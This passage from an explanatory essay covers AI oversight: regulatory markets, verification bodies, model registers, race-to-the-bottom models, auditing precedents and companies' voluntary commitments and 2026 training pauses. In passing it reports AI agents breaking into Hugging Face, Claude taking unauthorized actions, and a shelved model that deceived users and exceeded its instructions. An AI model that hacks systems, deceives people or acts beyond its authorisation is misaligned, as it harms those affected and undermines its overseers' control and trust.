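Hadfield and Freedman favour a similar arrangement, in which a government approves private "independent verification organisations" to check whether developers meet a safety standard. The government would define outcomes in areas such as biological risk, child safety and self-harm, and the organisations would compete for licences to design and run the tests. A developer that passed could defend itself more easily in court, and a bill in Ohio would have courts presume that it had taken reasonable care unless the victim showed otherwise. Insurers might charge the developer less, and large customers could refuse to buy from developers that hadn't passed.

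| | Regulatory market | Ball's scheme | Independent verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers join? | Yes | No | No, though customers or governments could insist |
| What do they gain? | Good standing with the government | Immunity from tort claims over misuse by others | A stronger defence in court, perhaps cheaper insurance |
| What if their overseer loses its licence? | They need another overseer | They lose their immunity | They need another verifier |

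Hadfield and Freedman think only a government can do four things: make value choices with democratic legitimacy, set minimum standards that bind everyone, decide who is liable for harm, and license the overseers. The need for binding minimums is a problem for voluntary verification, because a careless developer can stay outside the scheme and undercut those that joined. Hadfield and Freedman's own reasoning suggests that membership should be compulsory for the most serious risks.

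Support for these organisations has grown faster than detailed plans for them. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) find growing agreement on the conditions for good verification but little discussion of the institutions and policies that would secure them. Most plans cover catastrophic risks from frontier models, but Kalkar and colleagues want verification to cover applications in use as well, including at companies that adopt AI. The hiring case supports this broader scope, since tests of the model alone can miss discrimination.

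### A register of models and agents

Governments can't oversee models they don't know about. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) proposes that developers register their most advanced models with a national government before deploying them in that country. Developers would disclose the computing power and data used in training, the tests they had run, and what they knew about the models' abilities and risks. This information would stay confidential, and a model would not have to pass any test to be registered.

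Business customers would have to check that a model was registered and would face penalties if they didn't, much as employers must check that a new worker is allowed to work. Developers, including foreign ones, would then need to register to sell to these customers. The government could also suspend a model's registration, and customers would have to stop using it. For example, if one developer reported a dangerous ability that others had not tested for, officials could suspend similar models.

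Hadfield proposes a separate register for AI agents. An agent might sign contracts or hire people unsupervised, and anyone it harmed would need to know whom to sue. Registration would link each agent to a person or company legally responsible for it, just as companies register an address for receiving legal papers. If the government revoked an agent's registration, businesses would have to stop dealing with the agent.

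A model register is cheap compared with licensing and would help any of the other schemes. But its off-switch relies on customers checking the register, so it does nothing about models that a developer uses only internally. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, had no customers who could have checked the register.

### Why developers race

Any overseer has to contend with competition between developers. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models this competition as a race between two companies to build a valuable new AI capability. In the main example, the prize is worth 100 to a winner that works at a safe pace, and precautions cost 1. Skipping precautions makes a company 1.5 times as fast, which raises the value of the prize to 150 because it arrives sooner, but also creates a 60% chance of a disaster that wipes out the gain.

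Without a regulator, the payoffs are as follows, with the company's own payoff first and its rival's second:

| | Rival takes precautions | Rival skips them |
|---|---|---|
| **Company takes precautions** | 49, 49 | −1, 60 |
| **Company skips them** | 60, −1 | 30, 30 |

If both companies are careful, each has an even chance of winning and expects 50, minus the 1 it spends on precautions. If only one is careful, the careless company always wins and expects 40% of 150, or 60, while its rival loses the 1 it spent. If both are careless, each has an even chance of winning and expects 30.

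A company does better by skipping precautions whether its rival takes them (60 against 49) or not (30 against −1). Both companies therefore skip them and get 30 each, although both would have got 49 by being careful. With this speed advantage, the two companies together do better by being careful once the chance of disaster exceeds about 33%. But if companies learn by copying successful rivals, they settle on precautions only when that chance exceeds about 78%. Bova and colleagues call the range in between the "dilemma zone".

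Now suppose a regulator catches a careless company 60% of the time and slows it to half the safe pace. If it catches both companies, neither gets anything. The payoffs change to:

| | Rival takes precautions | Rival skips them |
|---|---|---|
| **Company takes precautions** | 49, 49 | 39, 44 |
| **Company skips them** | 44, 39 | 19, 19 |

In both cases, being careful is now a better bet than cheating. The regulator can achieve this without catching every cheater or shutting any company down, because delaying a cheating company gives its careful rival a good chance of winning.

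Companies can also underinvest in safety when they aren't racing each other. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a provider whose AI other firms build on. Those firms can be collectively willing to pay the provider to invest more in safety, but bargaining over fees doesn't lead them to do so. A legal minimum has no effect if it is below the level of safety the market already delivers. However, these results assume perfect enforcement, which a market of private regulators would have to provide.

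### How to pay the overseers

In Bova and colleagues' model, each private regulator decides whether to invest in good tests and staff. Regulators that invest catch 60% of careless companies and the others catch none, but investing costs an extra 1. The government cannot tell the two kinds apart in advance. It has a budget of 1.2 for each company a regulator oversees, and Bova and colleagues compare two ways of paying out this money.

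Under a bounty, the government pays only when the regulator catches a careless company. Under what Bova and colleagues call vigilant incentives, it pays every regulator but takes the money back if it finds that the regulator missed a careless company. AI companies can see how good their regulator is before they decide how to behave. They can always be careful, never be careful, or be careful only under a good regulator. The regulator's profit depends on which they choose:

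| Companies' behaviour | Bounty: good regulator | Bounty: cheap regulator | Vigilant: good regulator | Vigilant: cheap regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always careful | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Never careful | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Careful only under a good regulator | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The bottom row explains most of the results. Under a bounty, a good regulator deters companies from skipping precautions, so it catches nobody and loses the money it invested. Regulators learn not to invest, and companies start skipping precautions again. With vigilant incentives, the good regulator is paid for deterrence and earns 0.2, while the cheap one has to return its payment.

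Bova and colleagues calculate the long-run behaviour of 50 regulators and 50 AI companies that mostly copy their more successful peers and occasionally try something else. Bounties make almost no difference to safety. Vigilant incentives lead many, but not all, regulators to invest and companies to take precautions. When every company is careful, a regulator that has not invested still keeps its 1.2 (top row of the table), so regulators become complacent and some companies stop taking precautions.

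A larger payment would keep more regulators alert, but those regulators would also slow companies down in cases where the risk was worth taking. In the basic model, a risk easily qualifies as worth taking because a disaster harms only the company that caused it. Bova and colleagues give the example of language models, supposing that the risk of disaster is around 50% and that companies move four times as fast if they skip precautions. On those assumptions, a regulatory market would mostly do harm.

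The result changes when disasters also hurt outsiders. If the external harm is large, for example 20% of what society gains by having the new capability as soon as possible, a regulatory market clearly raises welfare. Overregulation is no longer an important concern, and higher payments and stricter detection become worthwhile. The companies behave as before, but preventing each disaster now avoids more harm. The 20% is an illustration, not a measured threshold. An attack on hospitals or a loss of control could easily do more external harm than that, in which case the model supports strict oversight.

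Bova and colleagues also compare the market with a government agency that detects carelessness equally well. The agency does better in the dilemma zone, where it makes every company careful, but it also keeps enforcing where the risks are low. Private regulators stop enforcing there because it isn't profitable, and this makes the market better overall. The comparison is a little unfair to governments, since a real agency could relax its rules. For the worst risks, the market also loses most of its advantage if large external harms make overregulation unimportant. The case for the market would then depend on the hope that private regulators detect more carelessness than officials could, which the model can't test because it gives both the same detection rate.

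The model is best read as a warning that a payment scheme that looks efficient can be self-defeating. It can't show how often real developers cut corners, because Bova and colleagues assume the payoffs and probabilities instead of estimating them from companies' behaviour. They also acknowledge that large developers may plan ahead more than companies that copy their peers. Real precautions come in degrees, and a company may believe it is being careful when it isn't.

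Vigilant incentives also require a government that can find problems a private regulator missed. OpenAI's own engineers took about two months to understand what their agents were doing, so government officials would struggle to find such problems without their own technical staff and access to the company's records.

### Overseers that compete by being lenient

The biggest gap in the model is that Bova and colleagues match each company with a regulator, whereas the actual proposals let companies choose. A company with a careful rival gets 60 by skipping precautions undetected and 49 by taking them, so a regulator that ignores skipped precautions is worth up to 11 to it. The government pays the regulator only 1.2. The two amounts may not be in the same units, but Bova and colleagues also think companies would probably pay more to regulators they expect to judge them favourably, and that the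 rewards for being first could outweigh anything a government offers.

Hadfield thinks regulatory capture is probably no more likely with private regulators than with public ones, and may be less likely, because a private regulator caught being lenient loses its licence and all its customers. Public regulators rarely face a penalty that severe, and they are exposed to political pressure and tight budgets.

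The threat of losing its licence deters a private regulator from lax inspection only if discovery is likely enough. Suppose a licence is worth $200 million to a regulator and a client offers $30 million in extra fees for an easy inspection. The regulator will refuse only if it sees more than a 15% chance of losing the licence. That chance is realistic where failures show up quickly, as with car accidents, but it will be far lower where the only visible failure is a rare catastrophe, unless the government runs its own tests. Hadfield and Clark cite the credit-rating agencies, which before the 2008 financial crisis had no formal government oversight and were shielded from liability for their mistakes.

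Ball's proposal would also give developers a reason to avoid overseers known for leniency. If the commission revoked a private body's licence, every developer that body had certified would lose its legal protection, including those that had done nothing wrong. Ball admits that revocation is a blunt instrument, meant for serious misconduct. Overseers could therefore expect to get away with minor leniency, and a careful developer might not know that its overseer was being lenient with another developer.

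*Frontier AI Auditing* warns that too much flexibility encourages companies to shop for favourable opinions and auditors to cut corners. It proposes a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of companies listed in the United States. This body could withdraw auditors' accreditation or, for lesser failures, fine them. The paper also calls for published measures of audit quality, such as whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. These measures could expose a lenient auditor before any disaster, but not if all the auditors were lenient.

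A government could also assign overseers to companies, which is closer to what Bova and colleagues modelled. Overseers would then have much less reason to please their clients, but also less reason to keep costs down. Competition on cost is part of what Hadfield, Clark and Ball hoped to gain from a market.

Frontier AI has too few companies for some of these remedies. Hadfield and Clark concede that a competitive market of regulators would be hard to sustain if only two or three companies developed a particular kind of AI. With five developers and three overseers, an overseer that lost one client might lose half its income, which makes it hard to be strict. If the government revoked an overseer's licence, one or two of the country's leading developers would have no overseer until another could take them on, so officials might hesitate to revoke it. Hiring software has many more vendors and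 employers, so an overseer there could afford to lose a client.

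## How other dangerous industries divide inspection

Aircraft makers, nuclear plants and listed companies must let outsiders check their work. Governments do some of these checks themselves and leave others to private firms. US officials inspect the computer security of nuclear plants, for example, while accounting firms audit companies' annual reports. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine such arrangements to work out which checks on advanced AI a public body should carry out.

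### The nine cases

Stein and colleagues began with sectors that the United States, the EU and the UK class as critical infrastructure. They kept those with especially fast innovation, judging by patents, and picked typical products or security systems from them. Eight of the nine cases are American, and the ninth is the EU's oversight of large online platforms.

The researchers rated each case low (1), medium (2) or high (3) on seven conditions: how uncertain the risk is, how much it could harm outsiders, how hard it is to verify that a company complies, how sensitive the information is, how concentrated the market is, how rare the auditors' skills are, and how much attention the public pays. Most of these are hard to measure directly, so they used substitutes, such as salaries for rare skills and Google News results for public attention. They also recorded who does the three jobs in an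 audit: developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it.

| What auditors check | Average rating | Jobs the public body takes part in |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | 2.7 | All three |
| Aircraft | 2.4 | All three |
| Medical software | 2.3 | All three |
| Large online platforms (EU) | 2.0 | All three |
| Cybersecurity of defence contractors | 1.9 | Two |
| Cybersecurity of power grids | 1.9 | Developing the method |
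| Ratings of financial securities | 1.5 | Developing the method |
| Company accounts | 1.4 | Developing the method |
| Radio devices | 1.4 | Developing the method |

Public bodies do more where the average rating is higher, though some of the ratings are doubtful. Medical software got a high rating for harm to outsiders because the closest entry in the UK's national risk register was an accident involving dangerous goods. By the study's own cut-offs, that entry should count as low. Correcting it would reduce the average for medical software to 2.0, but the pattern would still hold.

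The low rating for harm to outsiders from financial securities is a more serious problem. It is based on a technical failure at a bank, the closest entry in the register. Yet before the 2008 crisis, private agencies gave top credit ratings to securities backed by risky mortgages, and investors relied on those ratings. An industry may have private inspection because its risk is small or because people underestimated it.

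Stein and colleagues acknowledge that they recorded who does the auditing but not how well the audits work. They assume that an audit system works best when the auditor suits the industry's conditions. This assumption is reasonable, but it means the nine cases can't prove that public auditors do better where risks are high.

### The three-step logic

Stein and colleagues use these cases to derive a procedure for choosing an auditor. The first step is to decide whether the audit is critical, which depends on the potential harm to outsiders, the uncertainty of the risk, the cost of verification and the sensitivity of the information. If these factors are high, the auditor should be a public body or a private specialist that a public body appoints.

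Each of these conditions makes a lenient or careless auditor more dangerous. Strangers can't switch to a company with a stricter auditor. When a test takes weeks of expert work, few others can repeat it to catch an auditor's mistakes. A test that shows how to get weapons advice out of a model is dangerous if it leaks, so the testers may need security clearances. Stein and colleagues would let a company choose its own auditor only where the risks are well understood and the tests are standardised.

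The second step is to ask who has the necessary staff, skills and access, or could acquire them most efficiently. Efficiency matters more when an audit isn't critical. In the US, for instance, private laboratories test radio devices because the devices are too numerous and varied for the communications regulator to check each one, and engineers who can test them are not especially rare. The last step is to match the audit to the type of auditor with the qualities it needs.

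For AI, this leads to a split by type of audit. Public bodies would take part directly in testing models for critical risks, such as threats to national security, especially where testers need to examine a model's internal workings. Private auditors under public oversight could check how a company manages risk and, in most cases, how it protects its models and data from theft. They could also run benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) draws on this division in its treaty proposal.

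By contrast, a July 2026 Illinois law requires large frontier developers to undergo annual private audits of catastrophic risk from 2028, according to Kalkar and colleagues. The auditors must be competent and financially independent of the developers, but the law doesn't designate a public body to approve them. Stein and colleagues' reasoning implies that the state most needs to choose the auditor when the risk is catastrophic.

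### Aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) takes part in every stage of certifying an aircraft. Verification is expensive because it involves visiting factories and testing real aircraft, and some of the information is subject to export controls. Stein and colleagues estimate that about 1,800 FAA employees work on certification and inspection.

But the FAA also lets some aircraft company employees approve work on its behalf. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes how this delegation grew until Boeing was certifying 96% of the parts for its 737 MAX. Two of these aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, partly because of a flaw in the flight-control system. In internal surveys of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA, 39% reported "undue pressure" from management and 29% feared consequences if they raised safety concerns.

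The FAA's own engineers could not always stop Boeing either. A congressional investigation found that FAA managers had overruled their technical experts at Boeing's request, according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020). A 2020 law limited self-certification of safety-critical systems and strengthened whistleblower protections. The following year, a government watchdog found that the FAA still lacked thorough oversight of Boeing's deputised employees and was short of engineering resources, according to Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021).

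*Frontier AI Auditing* treats the Boeing crashes as a reason to use independent private auditors, partly because governments struggle to match private salaries. The crashes are strong evidence against letting a company's employees do the inspector's job, but weaker evidence for private auditors, who would have faced similar pressure if Boeing had chosen and paid them.

### Company accounts

A listed American company hires an accounting firm to check its annual report. Stein and colleagues rate the skills this requires as common and the risk to outsiders as low, and there are far too many companies for officials to audit them all.

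Enron's collapse showed how this arrangement can fail. The energy company paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Andersen was therefore checking work it had helped design, and it had a strong financial incentive to please Enron.

The scandal led Congress to pass the Sarbanes–Oxley Act in 2002. The act bars auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit, and it created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect the auditors. Listed companies must pay fees to fund the board, but they still choose and pay their own auditors. The board's inspectors have repeatedly found auditors working through checklists in ways that could miss systemic problems.

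*Frontier AI Auditing* says that financial audits have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud. AI audits could have the same weakness, because an auditor may depend on the developer for test results, logs and access to the model. An auditor with no other source of evidence could easily miss a result the developer concealed.

Both failures came from the inspector's dependence on the company. Boeing employed the people who certified its aircraft, and Enron paid Andersen's fees. Who employs and pays the inspectors may matter as much as whether the organisation responsible for them is public or private.

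### Keeping private auditors competent and independent

If private firms carry out an audit, Stein and colleagues want the state to accredit them, set quality standards and penalise firms that fall short. Officials would also need access to information held by the auditors and the companies they audit.

Kalkar and colleagues propose a more detailed way to end evaluators' dependence on their clients. AI companies would have to pay into a common fund, and a separately governed administrator would choose and pay the evaluator for each job. Evaluators couldn't sell advice to the companies they assess. Drug regulation is a partial precedent, since American drug makers pay fees towards the government's review of their products but don't choose the reviewer.

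The overseeing body would recheck a random sample of evaluations, the most consequential ones, and any that drew credible complaints. An evaluator with serious or repeated failures would get no new work. Kalkar and colleagues also suggest borrowing a practice from forensic laboratories, which mix simulated cases into their staff's normal work. A government could, for instance, give an evaluator a model with a hidden dangerous ability and see whether the evaluator found it. This would expose an incompetent evaluator without waiting for a disaster, but the government would need someone skilled enough to build the test.

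### Staff, skills and access

Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction such as the United States would need hundreds of public AI auditors if the risks prove critical and a few companies continue to dominate. For seven of the cases, they divided the number of public employees involved in auditing by the industry's revenue, then scaled the result to an American generative AI industry worth $25 billion in 2024.

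| Case | Public audit staff | Scaled to AI | Technical share | Access to company information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear cybersecurity | 40 | 1,250–2,000 | 40–60% | On demand |
| Aircraft | 1,800 | 600–900 | 70–90% | On demand |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 | 70–90% | On demand |
| Power grid cybersecurity | Under 30 | 250–400 | 70–90% | If officials suspect a problem |
| Securities ratings | 30 | Under 30 | 0–20% | Limited |
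| Company accounts | Under 30 | Under 30 | 70–90% | If officials suspect a problem |
| Radio devices | Under 30 | Under 30 | 20–40% | Limited |

Stein and colleagues call these figures rough, and revenue is a poor guide to the amount of work. If a developer doubles its sales without changing its model, the model does not need twice as much testing. The highest estimate comes from scaling up a staff of 40 who oversee a very small market. The figure for company accounts covers only two posts at the Securities and Exchange Commission and leaves out the oversight board's staff, so it understates the staff needed to supervise private auditors.

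A second estimate, built up from individual tasks, is more useful. Stein and colleagues asked 11 people at AI companies, regulators, universities and non-profits how much work it would take to audit one advanced model if the risks were critical. Running benchmarks would take one to three people for a week. Having experts probe the model for dangerous abilities would take 10 to 100 people for a month. Testing with access to the model's internals, studying how people use it, and assessing its wider effects on society would each take the same amount of work as the expert probing.

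Together, these four jobs take 40 to 400 person-months per model, so ten models a year would require 33 to 333 full-time staff. Even the lower figure is a sizeable technical team for one country, and neither figure includes people who check security or supervise private auditors.

The staff would need to include machine-learning engineers, cybersecurity specialists, social scientists and experts in fields such as biology. In most of the cases where officials inspect products themselves, technical specialists are the bulk of the staff. The public body would also need the right to visit facilities, examine security systems and, for the most serious tests, look inside the model. In the cases where public bodies are most involved, they can demand information without first suspecting wrongdoing.

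### Who should write the tests

*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) extends the nine-industry study to the question of who should write the tests that auditors run, and compares four arrangements. A safety institute can write a test itself, which protects secrets but is expensive. It can write one jointly with outside experts under contract, which adds specialist knowledge but requires more coordination. Governments or AI companies can fund independent groups to write tests, which allows more experiments but gives officials less control over quality. Finally, an AI company can write its own tests cheaply and expertly, but it has an interest in passing them.

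The memo lists eight numbered criteria for choosing between these arrangements, although its abstract mentions nine. Four concern the risk: the expertise it requires, whether the information is classified, how urgent the test is, and whether the test's developer has good reason to prevent the harm. The other four concern the method: how much access to the model it needs, what it costs, what technical skills it requires, and how easily an outsider can verify that it works.

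Thurnherr and colleagues apply the criteria in two steps. They first rule out anyone who lacks the skills, money, clearance or access to write the test. They then ask who among the rest is most suitable, considering speed, independence and whether officials could recognize a bad test written by someone with a conflict of interest.

Some tests check whether a model can give detailed instructions for making an advanced biological weapon. Writing one may require classified information, rare expertise and extensive access to the model, which rules out most universities and private firms. An AI company has the access but might lack the security clearance, and it would benefit from an easy test. Thurnherr and colleagues conclude that a public body should write these tests in-house.

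Thurnherr and colleagues give a different answer for tests of how much a model helps people use information that is already public. Researchers could compare how well people do a relevant task with and without the model, which takes biological expertise but little access to the model and probably nothing classified. Thurnherr and colleagues would have the government fund several independent groups to develop such tests, and perhaps require AI companies to develop some too. They reach the same conclusion for tests of hacking ability that don't require access to the model's internals, so the state doesn't have to write every test even for these serious risks.

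The memo has no example about bias, but its criteria can be applied to the hiring software that marks down older candidates. A simple test is to submit pairs of applications that differ only in the signs of the candidate's age, then compare the scores. This requires no classified information or access to the model's internals, and many statisticians could design it. The vendor, an employer, a university or an auditing firm could run it.

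The vendor might write the test fastest, but it would benefit from a flattering result. That conflict of interest matters less here than for the weapons test because an outsider can inspect the method and repeat it. An independent private group would be a suitable author, and a public agency could keep some of the applications secret so that the vendor couldn't tune its software to pass. The state would still have to define unlawful discrimination. It would also have to make employers hand over hiring records, since paired applications can't show how managers use the scores.

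### How AI differs

AI changes faster than aircraft or company accounts. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as developers alter their models and the surrounding software. Frequent changes require more audits, which favours private firms because governments are slow to hire. But fast change also makes tests harder to standardise, and Stein and colleagues would let companies choose their own auditors only if tests are standardised.

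In aviation, medicine and nuclear cybersecurity, officials learned from continued access to companies' information, wrote firmer guidelines and gradually passed more work to private auditors. For AI, officials might have to take work back when systems gain a new ability. A sensible arrangement would keep public bodies in charge of testing for new dangers, with accredited outside experts to call on, and hand tests to private auditors as those tests become routine.

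AI's harms are also less well measured. Stein and colleagues put AI's average rating between 1.7 and 2.9, a range that extends from below the rating for power grids to above the rating for nuclear plants. That range is too wide to establish how much public inspection AI needs overall. When a test concerns mass casualties, it makes sense to assume the risk is critical until there is better evidence, but that assumption wouldn't be reasonable for every chatbot.

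However, a public inspector using a bad test may still fail to elicit a model's dangerous abilities and wrongly conclude that it has none. Kalkar and colleagues would let evaluators conclude that the evidence is insufficient, so that a company can't pass by withholding information. A government would then have to decide whether that finding should block a release, an enforcement question that Stein and colleagues leave aside.

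The small number of leading developers strengthens the case for public inspection. Stein and colleagues assume six firms when they rate AI's market concentration, and a public body could plausibly test the main models of that many. But the FAA's relationship with Boeing shows that a public inspector can become too close to a dominant company. A public inspector of frontier AI would need its own engineers, secure funding and protection for staff who report unwelcome findings.

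Too many businesses use AI for any government to inspect every use. Kalkar and colleagues cite a survey in which 91% of North American respondents said their organisations used AI in at least one business function. For hiring software, private auditors could run standard tests while a public agency checked a sample of their work and investigated complaints.

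## What companies did when left to set their own rules

The United States had no law written for frontier models in 2023, so the White House asked companies for promises. Since then, the companies have made more promises, kept some and rewritten others. In 2026, they also held back models they could have trained or sold. Their record is a test of whether reputation and competition can make developers careful without government inspection.

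### The promises of 2023 and 2024

Seven companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, made eight commitments to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. They promised to test models for dangers such as help with weapons or hacking, share information about risks, protect unreleased models from theft and reward outsiders who found flaws. The other four commitments covered labelling AI-made content, reporting publicly on models' abilities and limits, researching risks to society such as bias, and working on problems such as cancer and climate change. The promises applied only to models more powerful than existing ones, and the companies intended to keep them until regulations covered the same issues.

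*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on their wording. A company got a point for each indicator if its public documents up to the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. The average score was 53%. OpenAI came top with 83% and Apple last with 13%, although Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. On six of the eight commitments, at least one company got full marks.

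Companies did worst by far on securing model weights, the learned numbers that make a model work. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Companies averaged 17% on this commitment, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

These scores measure disclosure as well as conduct. Wang and colleagues gave no credit for anything a company had done but not published, and companies have good reasons not to describe their defences against thieves. Some of the 11 also hardly develop models, so they had few weights to protect. But a promise that nobody outside the company can check gives the public little reassurance. The White House set up no way to monitor the commitments, and Wang and colleagues could not tell whether companies had changed their behaviour or had promised what they already planned to do.

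The six highest scorers all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers, and each scored at least 60%. This suggests that a few prominent companies that watch each other closely adopt voluntary practices first. A scheme that depends on such companies will have less effect on companies that nobody monitors.

Companies made the next round of promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Twelve companies have since published frontier safety frameworks, which describe how they will identify and control catastrophic risks. A typical framework is built around capability thresholds, and many also describe when the company would pause.

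### Grading the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve documents on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

The low marks partly reflect a demanding standard, since those industries have had decades to develop their methods and one of the researchers had helped devise the scheme. Comparing the companies with each other is more telling. A company that copied the best practice of any competitor on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so most companies are omitting measures that at least one rival has already agreed to take. The gap between best practice and the median is widest in governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them. The best practices there would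 earn 75%, while the median company scored 20%, and seven of the twelve scored zero for involving internal auditors.

The wording of many frameworks also makes them hard to enforce. Most companies say only that they "may consider" major steps such as pausing development, or that they will take them "as appropriate". Several measure risk relative to their competitors, so if every company became a little more careless, each could still meet its own standard. No company scored above 25% for defining how much risk it would accept.

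A more recent assessment, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), covers conduct as well as documents. Seven outside experts graded nine companies, according to Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The grades varied a lot by subject:

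| Subject | Best grade | Companies with an F |
|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | B+ | 0 |
| Governance and accountability | B | 4 |
| Current harms | B− | 2 |
| Safety frameworks | B− | 2 |
| Risk assessment | C+ | 4 |
| Existential safety | D+ | 6 |

The Future of Life Institute has campaigned for a pause in AI development since 2023, so its choice of subjects is not neutral. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) also points out that the grades don't show how safe a particular model is. But Stelling and colleagues used a different method and found the same ordering, with companies doing best at publishing information and worst at preparing for the most extreme failures.

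### The race to the top

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks a careful company can improve the whole industry. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) describes an attempt to get AI companies to compete on safety, which he calls a "race to the top". In such a race, one company shows that a responsible practice is compatible with commercial success, and its rivals copy the practice to avoid losing something they want.

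Responsible practices spread between companies mainly through recruitment, as Amodei explains in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Many people joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice, and Amodei asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, Amodei says, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect. Published safety research can also spread directly.

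This argument has some merit, because good AI researchers are scarce enough for employers to care what they think, and they can see inside the industry in a way that customers can't. But the evidence comes from an interested party, and a company can take an interest in a practice without adopting it. Rivals are most likely to copy practices that are easy to adopt and visible to recruits, such as publishing a framework. Recruits will find it much harder to judge whether a company would pause under the conditions set out in its framework.

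Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also objects that Anthropic is running two races at once. Amodei accepts that leading the field gives a company more influence on safety but also speeds the field up. That trade may be worthwhile if the leader's practices are good enough, but Mowshowitz thinks they are still far from adequate. If he is right, rivals learn to move faster, and the safeguards gained in return won't be sufficient.

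### Restraint in 2026

Publishing a framework is easy, so the decisions to hold back models in 2026 are better evidence of what companies will do voluntarily. After the break-in at Hugging Face and Anthropic's own incidents, both companies paused some training. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's pause lasted several weeks. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company also moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and stopped developing new features. Each team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its previous work.

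On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked without checking with them (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI gave up what looked like a major improvement, especially in tasks done without human help. But it still had new products to sell, having launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two other models the week before (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). It released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

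OpenAI's decision shows that a company will sometimes drop a finished model without a regulator ordering it to. It is weaker evidence that companies would do the same when customers can't see the danger, because a model that lies to its users and exceeds its instructions is also a bad product. Businesses would soon have noticed these faults, just as a shop's customers notice when its chatbot invents a refund policy.

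Anthropic's next step is harder to explain that way. On November 30, Amodei announced that the company would delay pretraining its next model, the first stage of training, by at least six weeks to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what people intend. No incident had prompted the delay, and Anthropic would extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from work on more powerful models to safety projects. Customers can hardly observe either weight security or alignment, and Wang and colleagues found that companies had the worst record on weight security.

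It is unclear how much the delay hurt Anthropic. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), but one day's trading in a company listed for less than two weeks proves little. If investors were rewarding the delay, Amodei's market-like forces may be stronger than sceptics think, though the company would also have sacrificed less. Anthropic was also developing models quickly before the delay. A few weeks earlier, the evaluator METR had estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before.

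### Why one company's delay buys so little

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants an early pause in AI research, gave a median estimate that Anthropic's delay of one training run would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks this is slightly too low. The gain is small because Anthropic has not stopped its research. Its engineers can keep improving training methods and existing models, so the run should benefit from much of what they learn before it starts in January.

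Anthropic also said it would try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on the next one. Lifland estimates that doing this for every new model would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, which is more than the one-off delay would gain. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, explain that the gain from such waits is limited because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Their calculation uses the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so it doesn't independently confirm the group's estimates.

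Competition limits the gain further, even if a company does stop completely. Suppose the leading developer is g weeks ahead of its nearest rival and delays its next model by d weeks, while the rival carries on. The date on which somebody first has such a model moves back by the smaller of the two numbers:

min(d, g)

If the leading company delays by six weeks and its rival is two weeks behind, the world gains only two weeks and the company loses its lead. A delay by a company that isn't leading gains nothing. Likewise, in the race Bova and colleagues model, a company that takes precautions alone loses to the one that doesn't. A rule that delayed every developer by six weeks would gain the full six weeks, at least until foreign rivals outside the rule caught up.

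If Anthropic uses the six-week delay to make its weights much harder to steal, that helps however quickly the next model arrives. Rivals might also copy its methods. The estimate of two to three days is a good reason not to count on one company to slow down AI, but it doesn't measure how much safer that company has become.

### Promises that companies took back

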